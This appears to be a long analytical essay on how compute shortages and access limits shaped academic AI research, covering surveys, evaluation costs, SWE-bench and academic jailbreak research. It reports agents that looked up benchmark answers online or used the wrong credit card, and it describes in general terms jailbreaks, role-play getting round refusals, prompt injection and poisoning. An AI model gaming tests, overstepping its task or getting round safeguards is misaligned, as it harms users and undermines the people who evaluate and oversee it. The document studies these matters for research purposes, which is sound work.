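This comment shows why the survey could miss part of the effect. Two doctoral students might both want to train large language models. One proposes such a project every year, and her supervisor turns it down because the department has too few GPUs. The other learned in his first month that there was no point in asking, and has worked on jailbreaks ever since. If both were surveyed on how often a lack of compute made them reject a project, she would answer "often" and he would answer "never", even though the shortage has changed his research more than hers.

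The two-year window has a similar effect, since a professor who gave up training large models in 2019 would have had nothing to report in 2022. Researchers who left for a company because of compute would appear in the survey as industry researchers, if they appeared at all. Gelles and colleagues suggest that self-selection of this kind also explains the worry among heavy users, because people who choose compute-intensive work are the ones who keep running into the limit.

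Hidden adaptation can explain any survey answer, though. If we take complaints about compute as proof that researchers are constrained, and a lack of complaints as proof that they have adapted, then no survey could count against the scarcity explanation. To test that explanation, we need to know what researchers would do with more compute.

The question about a doubled budget comes closest to testing this, and only about a fifth of respondents would have bought compute first. But doubling the budget of a group with four GPUs might give it eight, still far too few to train a large language model, so even someone who wanted to train one would have good reason to hire a colleague instead. It would be better to ask respondents what they would work on with a thousand GPUs and the engineers to run them. Khandelwal and colleagues inferred that most of their respondents would run larger experiments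 if they could, but researchers can do that without changing subject.

When Gelles and colleagues asked which resources the government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute, ahead of data and technical staff. Many who did not see compute as their main obstacle still wanted more of it. In written comments, some thought a government compute programme would do little for research, and one pointed out that much could be done at smaller scales.

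The respondent who avoided compute-heavy projects did not sound unhappy about it. If he or she would otherwise have trained large models, scarcity changed the topic. That counts as steering under the middle version of the claim, even though the respondent may have lost very little by the change. We also can't tell from the comment what the new topics were, and in June 2022 they need not have had anything to do with AI safety.

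### Which topics use the most hardware

If scarce compute pushed academics towards safety research, safety research should need less hardware than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues also compared GPU setups by topic across the conference papers they studied. They used a language model to assign each paper to one of 29 topics, based on the areas the conferences use to sort submissions.

Papers on AI agents, computer code, language modelling and models that handle images as well as text were well above the overall median. So were papers on resources and evaluation, the category for new datasets and ways of testing models. Older subjects were at the lower end, including syntax (how sentences are built), sentiment analysis (whether a text is positive or negative) and discourse (how sentences connect). Chen and colleagues mention only the clearest examples, which do not include interpretability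 or safety, so we can't tell from this where those two subjects fall.

The result for evaluation counts against the idea that it is a refuge for groups without hardware, but it may overstate how much computing power evaluation needs. Researchers who test models through an API use no GPUs of their own, so their papers have none to report and drop out of the comparison. The remaining evaluation papers come from researchers who ran the models themselves, and a large open-weight model may need eight GPUs just to fit in memory. Most papers also give too little information to correct for running time. When Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPU use, only 92 gave any indication of the running time, the number of runs or the amount of text processed.

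Typical machines became much faster between 2020 and 2025, so a topic that became popular late will also rank high because most of its papers are recent. This probably raises the figures for AI agents and may raise those for evaluation. AI agents and computer code still stood out when Chen and colleagues compared each paper only with others from the same year.

Among papers on the same topic, at the same conference and in the same year, those with at least one company author reported 85% more GPU capacity. Academics often studied the same subjects as companies, but with less computing power. This fits the Georgetown survey, in which people revised their projects more often than they rejected them.

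Hao and colleagues sorted papers on foundation models by the stage of a model's life they dealt with, which gives a clearer idea of where a group can use fewer GPUs. About 13% concerned pretraining, 36% fine-tuning and other later training, and 49% finished models in use. Only the pretraining papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest. Papers on security, including attacks on models, reported a lower median number of GPUs, but the difference could be due to chance. Papers on explaining how models work did not differ significantly either.

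A group that is short of chips therefore has a good reason to avoid pretraining. It has much less reason to choose security research over, say, adapting an existing model to translate legal documents, since both seem to need about the same number of GPUs. Scarcity can explain why a group works on existing models, but not why it studies their security.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, so the test could easily miss a real difference if few of those were security papers. A language model gave each paper a single label based on its title and abstract. The GPU counts also leave out spending on API access, which may be high for a large evaluation of a commercial model.

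Hao and colleagues also found that academics were still studying foundation models. These models were the subject of about 2% of accepted papers at the eight conferences in 2022 and about 35% in 2024, and the number of papers on finished models grew most. About three-quarters of the foundation-model papers they collected had a senior author at a university. Besiroglu and colleagues measured a fall in the academic-only share, but over a different period and with a stricter definition. Hao and colleagues count a joint paper with a company as academic if its senior author is at a university. Even so, the findings suggest that academics moved in large numbers into a field where companies built the main models being studied. The models academics used most were Meta's open-weight Llama family.

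### What reviewers expect

Scarce compute could also influence what academics study through peer review. If reviewers turn down papers with small experiments, academics will choose questions that small experiments can settle. A respondent to Gelles and colleagues complained that reviewers often rejected papers for having too few experiments when the authors lacked the compute to run more.

The figures on acceptance are less striking. Of the eight conferences Hao and colleagues studied, only the machine-learning conference ICLR publishes the papers it rejects. They compared 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers on foundation models with accepted ones. On average, the rejected papers used fewer GPUs and had fewer authors, but the two sets overlapped almost entirely. A few accepted papers with very large GPU setups could account for the difference in average GPU use. Research groups with more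 GPUs may also have more experienced authors, which would help their papers whatever the hardware. The comparison also leaves out papers that researchers never wrote because they expected reviewers to reject them.

The Conference on Language Modeling, which first met in 2024, asks reviewers to remember that most researchers have no access to large-scale compute. The organisers accept that some small-scale results will not hold for larger models, but they want the conference to take that risk. The ACL and EMNLP conferences tell reviewers not to mark a paper down for using a simple method.

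Extra hardware is also associated with only a modest gain in citations. Chen and colleagues ranked each paper by its citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. A tenfold increase in GPU capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points, or 2.7 after controlling for the authors' earlier citations and experience and their institutions' standing. A researcher who cares mainly about recognition would therefore gain little by seeking more GPUs within her topic. Because the study compares papers on the same topic, it does not show whether she would do better to change topics.

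### How researchers describe the change

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language-processing researchers, about two-thirds of them academics, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviews lasted around an hour each and took place between November 2022 and May 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Many interviewees thought that building large systems was moving out of academics' reach. One feared the emergence of an "upper class of AI", and others expected that most researchers would only be able to build on large models they could not reproduce. Some expected clever people to find methods that needed less compute. Researchers at large technology companies also felt short of compute, which suggests that a sense of scarcity is a poor guide to how much compute someone has.

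One interviewee also felt that reviewers now expected academics to match Google's system. In the past, this person recalled, everyone accepted that Google's system would do better because Google could use the whole internet.

Interviewees also described a cycle that could explain much of the turn to safety research even without a shortage of chips. When a powerful new method appears, researchers rush to apply it to every task they can think of. Once the easy results are gone, researchers turn to its flaws, and work on interpretability, bias and efficiency becomes more prominent. Eventually someone finds a new method and the cycle starts again. One researcher saw this pattern after AlexNet in image recognition and after BERT in language processing.

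The rise in papers about BERT fits this account. BERT was small enough for many university groups to run and adapt, though Besiroglu and colleagues note that pretraining the larger versions could already cost too much for an academic project. If large language models set off the same cycle, many academics would have turned to testing and analyzing them even with thousands of GPUs.

Concerns about status pushed academics in the same direction. Many interviewees looked down on work that only raised a benchmark score or applied a known method to a new task. One mid-career researcher was content to leave that work to graduate students and do something more interesting. But some work on finished models also had low status. Several interviewees looked down on the new wave of papers on prompting, the search for inputs that get better answers from a model, and most doubted the scientific value of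 experiments on models whose internals they could not inspect.

If the cycle explains the turn, research on models' flaws should decline when a new method arrives, whereas if scarcity explains it, that research should continue for as long as groups have few GPUs. None of the studies above followed the same groups from before 2022 to afterwards while recording their hardware, so they cannot show which explanation is right. The interviews also drew on a narrow sample. Gururaja and colleagues found participants partly through other participants' recommendations, the academics all came from research-intensive universities, nearly all in the West, and everyone had already published several papers. The sample would not have included someone who had given up on the field for lack of compute.

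Several interviewees put more weight on convenience than on cost. One told Gururaja and colleagues that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Researchers used to write most of their own code, but by the time of the interviews many started from the same few software libraries and the same downloaded models. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main archive of language-processing research cited BERT. Some interviewees saw these tools as a hidden form of funding, because they let a small group take on projects it could not otherwise have afforded. The tools also made other kinds of work relatively harder, since a group that didn't use them had to build everything itself.

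A downloadable language model saves a university group the cost of pretraining, which makes studying that model easier than almost anything else the group could do with large language models. The number of GPUs in the department is only part of the reason a group chooses this work. If Meta had never released Llama, a group with four GPUs would have had far fewer models to study.

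## Why did university groups take up testing models they did not build?

Testing finished models through an API needs less hardware than any other work a group can do on them. Company secrecy also encouraged this kind of testing. Casper and colleagues note that academics historically evaluated models whose parameters, data and methods were open. Companies then began to keep those details private while selling access to the models, so most outsiders could examine the most capable ones only by sending in text and studying the output.

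### What a black-box test needs

A black-box evaluation needs a set of tasks, a rule for scoring the answers, and enough API credit to collect them. Suppose a researcher gathers 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. A short program can send each question to the model, check the chosen letter, and calculate the share of correct answers. Testing a second model may only require changing a name in the program. Open-ended answers are harder to score because a person or a second language model has to judge them, which adds to the cost.

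Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices from September 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. If each of the exam's 1,000 questions takes 500 tokens, and each answer takes another 500, the model reads half a million tokens and writes half a million. The test then costs $45 on Claude Opus 4.1 ($7.50 + $37.50) and 25 cents on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

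Some published tests of language models cost from a few dollars to just over $1,000. The main experiment in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) made 16,564 calls to eight models for $5.35 and took about nine hours on consumer hardware. Follow-up experiments cost about $45. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of how often models invent the names of software packages, collected about 200,000 answers from five models for an estimated $1,160. About 40,000 of those answers came from a DeepSeek model and cost $11, while the same number from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $427.

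Testing a model through an API suits the typical academic group because it leaves the group's few GPUs free. A student doesn't have to queue for them before a deadline, and can design the test, run it and write it up as first author within a few months. But API credit costs money, and few of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had a budget for cloud computing, which is a similar running expense. A student can find $50, and some groups get free credits, but few groups could pay for a test that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

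### SWE-bench, from a university paper to an industry standard

SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix bugs in real software, shows what a university team could do with these resources. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), at Princeton and the University of Chicago, thought that models had outgrown the existing tests, which mostly posed self-contained programming exercises that a few lines of code could solve. They present the benchmark as an answer to that problem, and nothing in the paper suggests that they would rather have trained a large model.

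They took their tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report bugs there as "issues", and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests". The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code works. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test failed before and passed afterwards. This left 2,294 tasks.

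A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and writes a change to that code. Software applies the change and runs the tests, so nobody has to mark anything by hand. The model solves the task only if every test passes, including a median of 51 that check whether the change has broken something else. Programmers had already reported the bugs, fixed them and written the tests for their own purposes, so the team got expert work for free.

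The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Even at this stage, the cost of API access restricted the work, and in one comparison Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks "due to budget constraints". Whole projects run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so the team used search software to pick out the relevant files. One limit they tried was 27,000 tokens of code per task. At that limit, a full run would use about 62 million input tokens, more than six times the combined input and output of all eight models in *The Paradox of Robustness*. Partly because of the expense, the team released a "Lite" version with 300 tasks.

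The group also had some hardware of its own, which it used to fine-tune two open-weight models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle supported the group.

Companies took up SWE-bench in a revised form. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), it produced the new version with the SWE-bench team. Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and some of the issues were too vague to have one right solution. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500. That took more than 5,000 expert reviews, far more than a student with an API account could organise. Developers of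 frontier models then routinely reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified when they released a model, and the best score had reached 80.9% by early 2026.

The academic team kept running its own SWE-bench leaderboard. On 19 February, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results because they did not come from the companies themselves, but noted that the leaderboard was "infrequently updated".

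Four days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the task described only one.

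These 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only about 3 points above 80.9%.

The other trouble was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task did not mention, and the model's written reasoning cited that setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some of them. Gemini recited parts of the problem description and the fix word for word when given only a task's identification code.

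OpenAI competes with the other companies that report SWE-bench Verified scores, so its criticism of the benchmark needs some outside support. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had curated itself, and Epoch AI, which publishes its own results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" there.

Contamination is a particular problem for universities. SWE-bench was cheap to build because its material was public, but companies train their models on public material. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being, but for the longer term it favoured tasks that experts write in private, an approach it called "resource-intensive". If a trustworthy coding benchmark requires such tasks, the next one will be much harder for a university group to build.

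Other university-led evaluations get their tasks and scores in different ways. Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) runs many models through one broad collection of existing tests. Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, lets visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, so the public supplies both the tasks and the scoring. One update of the leaderboard for *MedHELM* (2025), a medical suite in the HELM family, would cost up to $11,739 for nine models and 35 benchmarks. This upper bound assumes that every model writes answers of the maximum length, and it includes payment for a "jury" of language models to grade open-ended answers.

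### Are universities the right people to do it?

Price explains why academics could test companies' models. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics are also the right people to do it, for two reasons. The first is that university researchers, especially those with tenure, are independent and can criticise a technology without working for a firm that has invested in it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, after which Google reportedly dismissed an employee who had co-written it.

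The second reason is that academics are more likely to publish what goes wrong, since a company that does so may reveal trade secrets or harm its reputation. As evidence, Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 94 conference papers that presented new models. All-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, while a fitted trend puts the figure for all-company teams at about 49%. The sample is small, and sharing code is only loosely related to admitting failures.

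The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton that tests AI agents, is a more direct example. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Kapoor and colleagues read the records of their agents' runs, with help from another language model, instead of relying on the final scores. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, and some had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. The group also learned from the records that one of the agent programs they had used contained leaked test data. They had spent a significant sum on that program's results, but they threw them out and reported this in the paper.

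Companies do have reasons to examine their own models, and they can watch how a system behaves with real customers, which academics cannot. Companies sometimes publish failures too, as OpenAI's audit shows. Evaluators can also have financial ties to the firms they evaluate, wherever they work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a well-known set of hard mathematics problems, though Epoch AI developed and owns a later set of open problems itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* distinguishes external auditors, who work under contract to the audited organisation, from third-party auditors, who do not. A professor who buys API credit with a research grant is a third-party auditor, though she still depends on the company to keep selling it to her.

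Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless expected academics to lose ground in scrutinising the largest models, as companies shared less.

I know of no count of who evaluates which models, but individual cases suggest that the prediction was about half right. Companies did withhold the parameters of their best models, but they sold API access to almost anyone, and that is enough access to run a test like SWE-bench. University groups designed several of the evaluations that companies came to care about most, so the independence argument has held up better than the prediction on test design. The prediction looks stronger on who runs the tests on each new frontier model, because the tests are expensive to run.

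### The rising cost of a test

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025: one of hard science questions, one of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest market price at the time. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, but the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year.

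The price per token can fall while the cost of testing the best model rises, because better models do far more computing per answer. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a token price that falls tenfold while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. By their estimates, if testing the best model cost $100, testing the best model two years later would cost from $900 to more than $32,000. This range is rough because only five to seven models set a new record on each benchmark. Across all the models they studied, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, although for some models it reached thousands of dollars.

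A group can therefore still test at low cost if it settles for cheaper or older models. The newest models are harder to afford, and showing what they can do is often what makes an evaluation worth publishing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the expense is hard on small academic groups and has encouraged private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can pay to test many models but publish only part of what they learn.

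Testing agents costs even more. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. A run used about 115,000 tokens on average, compared with 1,000 for a question in the imaginary exam. The work also took much more engineering than a typical student project, and the paper has about thirty authors. The tests could have taken weeks if run one after another, so the team wrote software to spread them over hundreds of rented machines. Setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week.

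The bill exceeds the price of a machine with four A6000 GPUs, which Khandelwal and colleagues put at roughly $27,000 and which a group would still own afterwards. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in API fees. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model on eight A100s costs about the same in depreciation. But the university already owns that hardware, whereas the API fees are new spending. A group with GPUs and no cash may now find it harder to afford evaluating agents than training a model of that size.

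A single run can cost much more than the median. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the company's community pages, reports that one run of a frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, can cost up to $2,829 before discounts for reused text. It concludes that the cost of evaluation now "changes who can do it".

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI launched in September 2026, goes further still. It consists of 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how it works. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Nobody had solved the problems when the benchmark appeared, so no model could have learned the answers in training, and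 the checking is automatic. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with up to 72 hours and $300 to spend. The most a full run can cost is

68 problems × $300 = $20,400 for one model.

For the five systems in the paper, the ceiling is $102,000. The paper reports a score above zero for only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems (3%).

 

The authorship shows one way universities and testing organisations may divide the work in future. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose from 652 open problems on the basis of interest and difficulty. His co-author works at Epoch AI, which runs the tests. Choosing problems takes judgement, which a university can supply without GPUs or API credit.

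The table compares these evaluations. Because they differ in both size and kind, the last column shows how much the cost of testing one model can vary, but it can't be used to judge how that cost has changed over time.

| Evaluation | What it covers | Total cost | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Paradox of Robustness* | 16,564 short calls to eight models | $5.35 | $0.67 |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | About 200,000 answers from five models | $1,160 | $232 |
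| *MedHELM* | Nine models on 35 medical benchmarks | Up to $11,739 | Up to $1,304 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 21,730 agent runs with nine models | About $40,000 | About $4,400 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Five systems on 68 open problems | Up to $102,000 | Up to $20,400 |

Spending less on a test can also give a wrong result. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave frontier models large budgets on tests in areas such as cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics, and found that fixed-budget evaluations can systematically understate what agents can do. A university group that stops each run at a few dollars may therefore conclude that a model cannot do a task it would have completed with a larger budget.

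The Princeton-led group found $40,000 for agent evaluation even as such work became more expensive. This suggests that some academics test other people's models because they think it matters, not only because it is cheap, though one well-connected project cannot show what most groups will do.

### What a model's answers cannot show

Testing through an API also makes the researcher dependent on a product that someone else controls. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone. Services that resell access to many models may deliver versions that store the parameters at different precision, again under one name. During the project, OpenAI removed an option from the API for two of its models, which broke several of the group's agent programs. Two researchers who run the same test a month apart may therefore get different results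 even if neither made a mistake.

A provider can also withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the test. Gundlach and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their price data, where some older models became more expensive because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because a group can keep its own copy.

Casper and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, meaning a formal check of whether a system meets some standard. A language model can receive so many different inputs that testers can try only a tiny share, and they have to guess which ones matter. Testers can easily miss failures that only unusual inputs set off, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They also cannot separate the model from the filters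 around it, so they may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, auditors could look for such faults directly. They could also fine-tune the model to see whether it has harmful abilities that its ordinary answers do not reveal. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Anyone who could search a company's training data could check whether it contained the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Even OpenAI, a leading developer, could not do this with its rivals' data and could only question their models and see what they recited.

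Companies worry that such access would let their models leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run whatever analysis they like on the developer's machines without being able to copy the parameters, with secure rooms and legal agreements as safeguards.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to run black-box tests. Its main reason is that a harmful answer can be attributed with certainty to the system that gave it, whereas the meaning of a pattern in the activations is open to dispute. Black-box tests also cost less and reveal no trade secrets, which makes them easier to repeat regularly. The paper accepts that they cannot show some things, such as what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. It suggests treating an audit as a statistical test of a definite claim, and letting the claim determine how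 much further access the auditor needs.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, since both hold that some audits need more than a model's answers. A student with API credit can prove a model capable of writing working attack software by getting it to do so once. Showing that a model cannot do so is much harder from outside, because a thousand failures may only mean that the tester asked badly or stopped too soon. University groups working through an API are therefore much better placed to refute a company's assurance that its model is safe than to confirm it.

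## Why did university groups take up attacking language models?

Jailbreaking suits a small group because one dangerous answer is enough to refute a company's assurance that its chatbot is safe. Getting that answer may take little more computing power than a conversation, and the result fits on a page and concerns a product that many readers use. This explains why university groups could attack language models, but not why they wanted to. Some of them had been attacking other kinds of model for years.

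### What an attack needs

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, wrote that outside researchers mostly attacked Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's models, such as those behind ChatGPT. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The 23 authors, most at American universities, based this on their own experience rather than a count of papers. Anyone could buy access to OpenAI's models through an API, and ChatGPT had more than 100 million users a week, so a flaw there could affect many people. Anyone could download Llama 2. Its smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, fits on one 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card, so a typical academic setup could run four copies at once.

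Measuring how often a jailbreak works is harder than showing that it works once. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problem for large language models (LLMs). Early studies searched the model's answer for set phrases, while later ones used a second language model to judge whether the answer was harmful. Many such tests count every answer that is not a refusal as a success. Suppose a researcher sends 100 forbidden requests and the model refuses 40 of them, but only 20 of the other 60 answers contain anything dangerous. The success rate is 60% by the loose rule and 20% by the strict one. People without expert knowledge can't easily judge the answers either, for example whether instructions for a bomb would work. A shortage of experts may therefore limit a careful study before a shortage of GPUs does.

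Extra hardware also helped less than it had in earlier attack research. Automated search found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues reported that people writing prompts by hand still beat automated methods on language models.

Other kinds of attack research need far more resources. The table shows what a rigorous experiment in each would need, based on the case studies by Rando and colleagues.

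| Branch | What researchers want to know | What a rigorous experiment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Can any input get a harmful answer? | A finished model, downloaded or used through an API |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | Can further training restore a dangerous ability that the developer tried to block? | An open-weight model and enough GPUs to fine-tune it |
| Prompt injection | Can instructions planted in a web page or e-mail take control of an agent? | A realistic set of tools and tasks for the agent |
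| Poisoning | Can tampered training data change how a model behaves? | Models trained from scratch with and without the tampered data |
| Membership inference | Was a particular text in the training data? | The same model trained with and without that text |

Rando and colleagues consider rigorous poisoning experiments on leading models infeasible because of the cost of training. An attack specialist with four GPUs has a good reason to study jailbreaks instead, or poisoning in much smaller models. Scarce computing power probably influences which topics these researchers choose, but they already wanted to attack models.

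### A decade of attacks on image classifiers

Researchers were attacking machine-learning systems long before ChatGPT. Rando and colleagues start their history with spam filters in 2004. From 2013, many papers studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would still recognise them but a classifier mislabels them. A common version of the problem let the attacker change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Anyone could then compare two defences by counting how many altered images each classifier still labelled correctly.

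Researchers had reasons to attack machine-learning models that did not depend on a shortage of chips. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences whose first author was Nicholas Carlini, lists the danger from real attackers as one. Another was the gap between people and machines, since small changes to an image could reduce a classifier that normally outperformed humans to random guessing. Researchers attacked these image classifiers even though the models were small enough for them to build and retrain, so the later attacks on language models need not have been a substitute for building.

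Some of the same people then turned to language models. Carlini published on the robustness of neural networks in 2017. He and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, another specialist in such attacks, later co-wrote a study of whether the training that makes a chatbot behave well can withstand an attacker. Both also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, in which Carlini and Javier Rando list Anthropic as their affiliation. A shortage of chips cannot explain why people at Anthropic attack language models, although a company has its own reasons to do so, such as protecting its products.

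These researchers moved on to language models before they had solved the old problem. Rando and colleagues say that even robustness to tiny changes in images remains largely unsolved. They also describe a view they do not fully share, that the image problem was always a simplified exercise and language models finally gave the field real security problems to work on. If that view is right, researchers turned to language models because the work was important.

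A shortage of computing power may matter more for newcomers. The position paper describes a whole field changing its subject, but it doesn't count how many authors of jailbreak papers came from that field. A jailbreak paper from 2024 might come from a laboratory that had spent ten years attacking image models, or from a student who would have trained language models if the department had owned enough GPUs. Counting the authors who had published on adversarial examples before 2022 would show how much of the growth came from researchers already in the field, but not why the others joined.

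### Do more jailbreak papers help?

Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay for the ICLR conference, likens jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to outscore one another on the same image-recognition test. Rando complains that academics now compete for slightly higher success rates and learn little about why safeguards fail. Researchers already know, for example, that role-play can get round a model's refusals, so a new fictional scenario that works 5% more often on the same models does not reveal a new weakness. Rando adds that the field still tests robustness with one of the early automated attacks and largely ignores its slightly improved successors.

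He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. According to *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, security researchers did not follow the original paper with hundreds of variations. The later papers that mattered found fundamentally new ways to exploit the error or defend against it. Rando wants the main conferences to hold jailbreak papers to a similar standard. A paper should break a defence that its makers claim is robust, or examine a new kind of system, such as an agent.

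The papers Rando criticises are easy to produce because jailbreaking takes few resources. Within months, a student can download a model, slightly change a known method and report a higher score. In the essay, Rando relies on his own reading of the literature and does not count how many papers fit this description.

Rando reports that some colleagues defended incremental papers because they bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather see newcomers work on problems where they could make more difference. Others told him that systems are becoming harder to break. Rando attributes most of that improvement to the extra components that companies place around closed models, and he notes that attackers have broken every available system in some way.

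A stronger argument for outside attacks, made by Longpre and colleagues, is that they expose failures a developer's own staff miss. After companies had released their models, outside researchers found weaknesses in languages with little training text. They also found that persuasion techniques could defeat the safeguards and that customers could remove them through the fine-tuning services companies sell. A developer's safety team may be too small and too uniform in background to anticipate everything users around the world will try.

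These discoveries would probably meet Rando's standard too, because each revealed a different kind of weakness. He could agree with Longpre and colleagues that all of them were valuable and still disagree about the typical jailbreak paper. The examples also don't prove the companies were unaware of the problems, since a company may know of a flaw and say nothing. Longpre and colleagues are also outside testers asking for better access, so they have a stake in the answer.

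In their 2025 position paper, Rando and colleagues recognise two good reasons for attack research, and they want each paper to state which one applies. Papers that demonstrate a real danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure "harmful" exactly. For papers that aim at scientific understanding, they recommend small, well-defined problems like the old limit on changes to an image. Such problems may well suit a group with four GPUs, since they need a precise question more than a famous target.

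### Permission to attack

A university group also needs permission, which more hardware would not provide. According to Longpre and colleagues, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many of the activities that attack research involves, including jailbreaking. The companies wrote these rules to stop misuse and enforced them unevenly. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had each suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had reported that its system had a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and opening a new account is difficult when a company has blocked their credit card and e-mail address.

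The threat can change which questions researchers ask. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that some of them waited to see what happened to others, shared results only with friends, or chose milder topics, such as attacks that produce text instead of offensive images. These accounts come from people who went ahead despite the risk, not from anyone the rules deterred altogether, so they may understate the effect.

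The risk of being banned also helps explain why academics so often attack Llama. A company cannot cut off researchers by closing their accounts when the model runs on the university's own machines, although Meta kept the right to withdraw a user's permission to use Llama 2. A group that prefers small open-weight models may therefore be avoiding a ban, as well as working around company secrecy or a shortage of chips.

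The law added to the uncertainty. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and companies had already used it against security researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get round technical protections on copyrighted work. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

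Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. The researcher reports flaws promptly, usually keeps the details private for up to 90 days, and leaves other people's data alone. The company would not be the only judge of good faith.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company promises not to suspend accounts for such research. Universities or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run an open appeals process. One body they suggested was the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing time and access to models.

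One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would depend on what a person had done, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. They admit that the technical commitment is harder, because a company has to distinguish researchers from attackers who send the same kinds of request. A university that approved its own staff would take responsibility for any misuse of their accounts.

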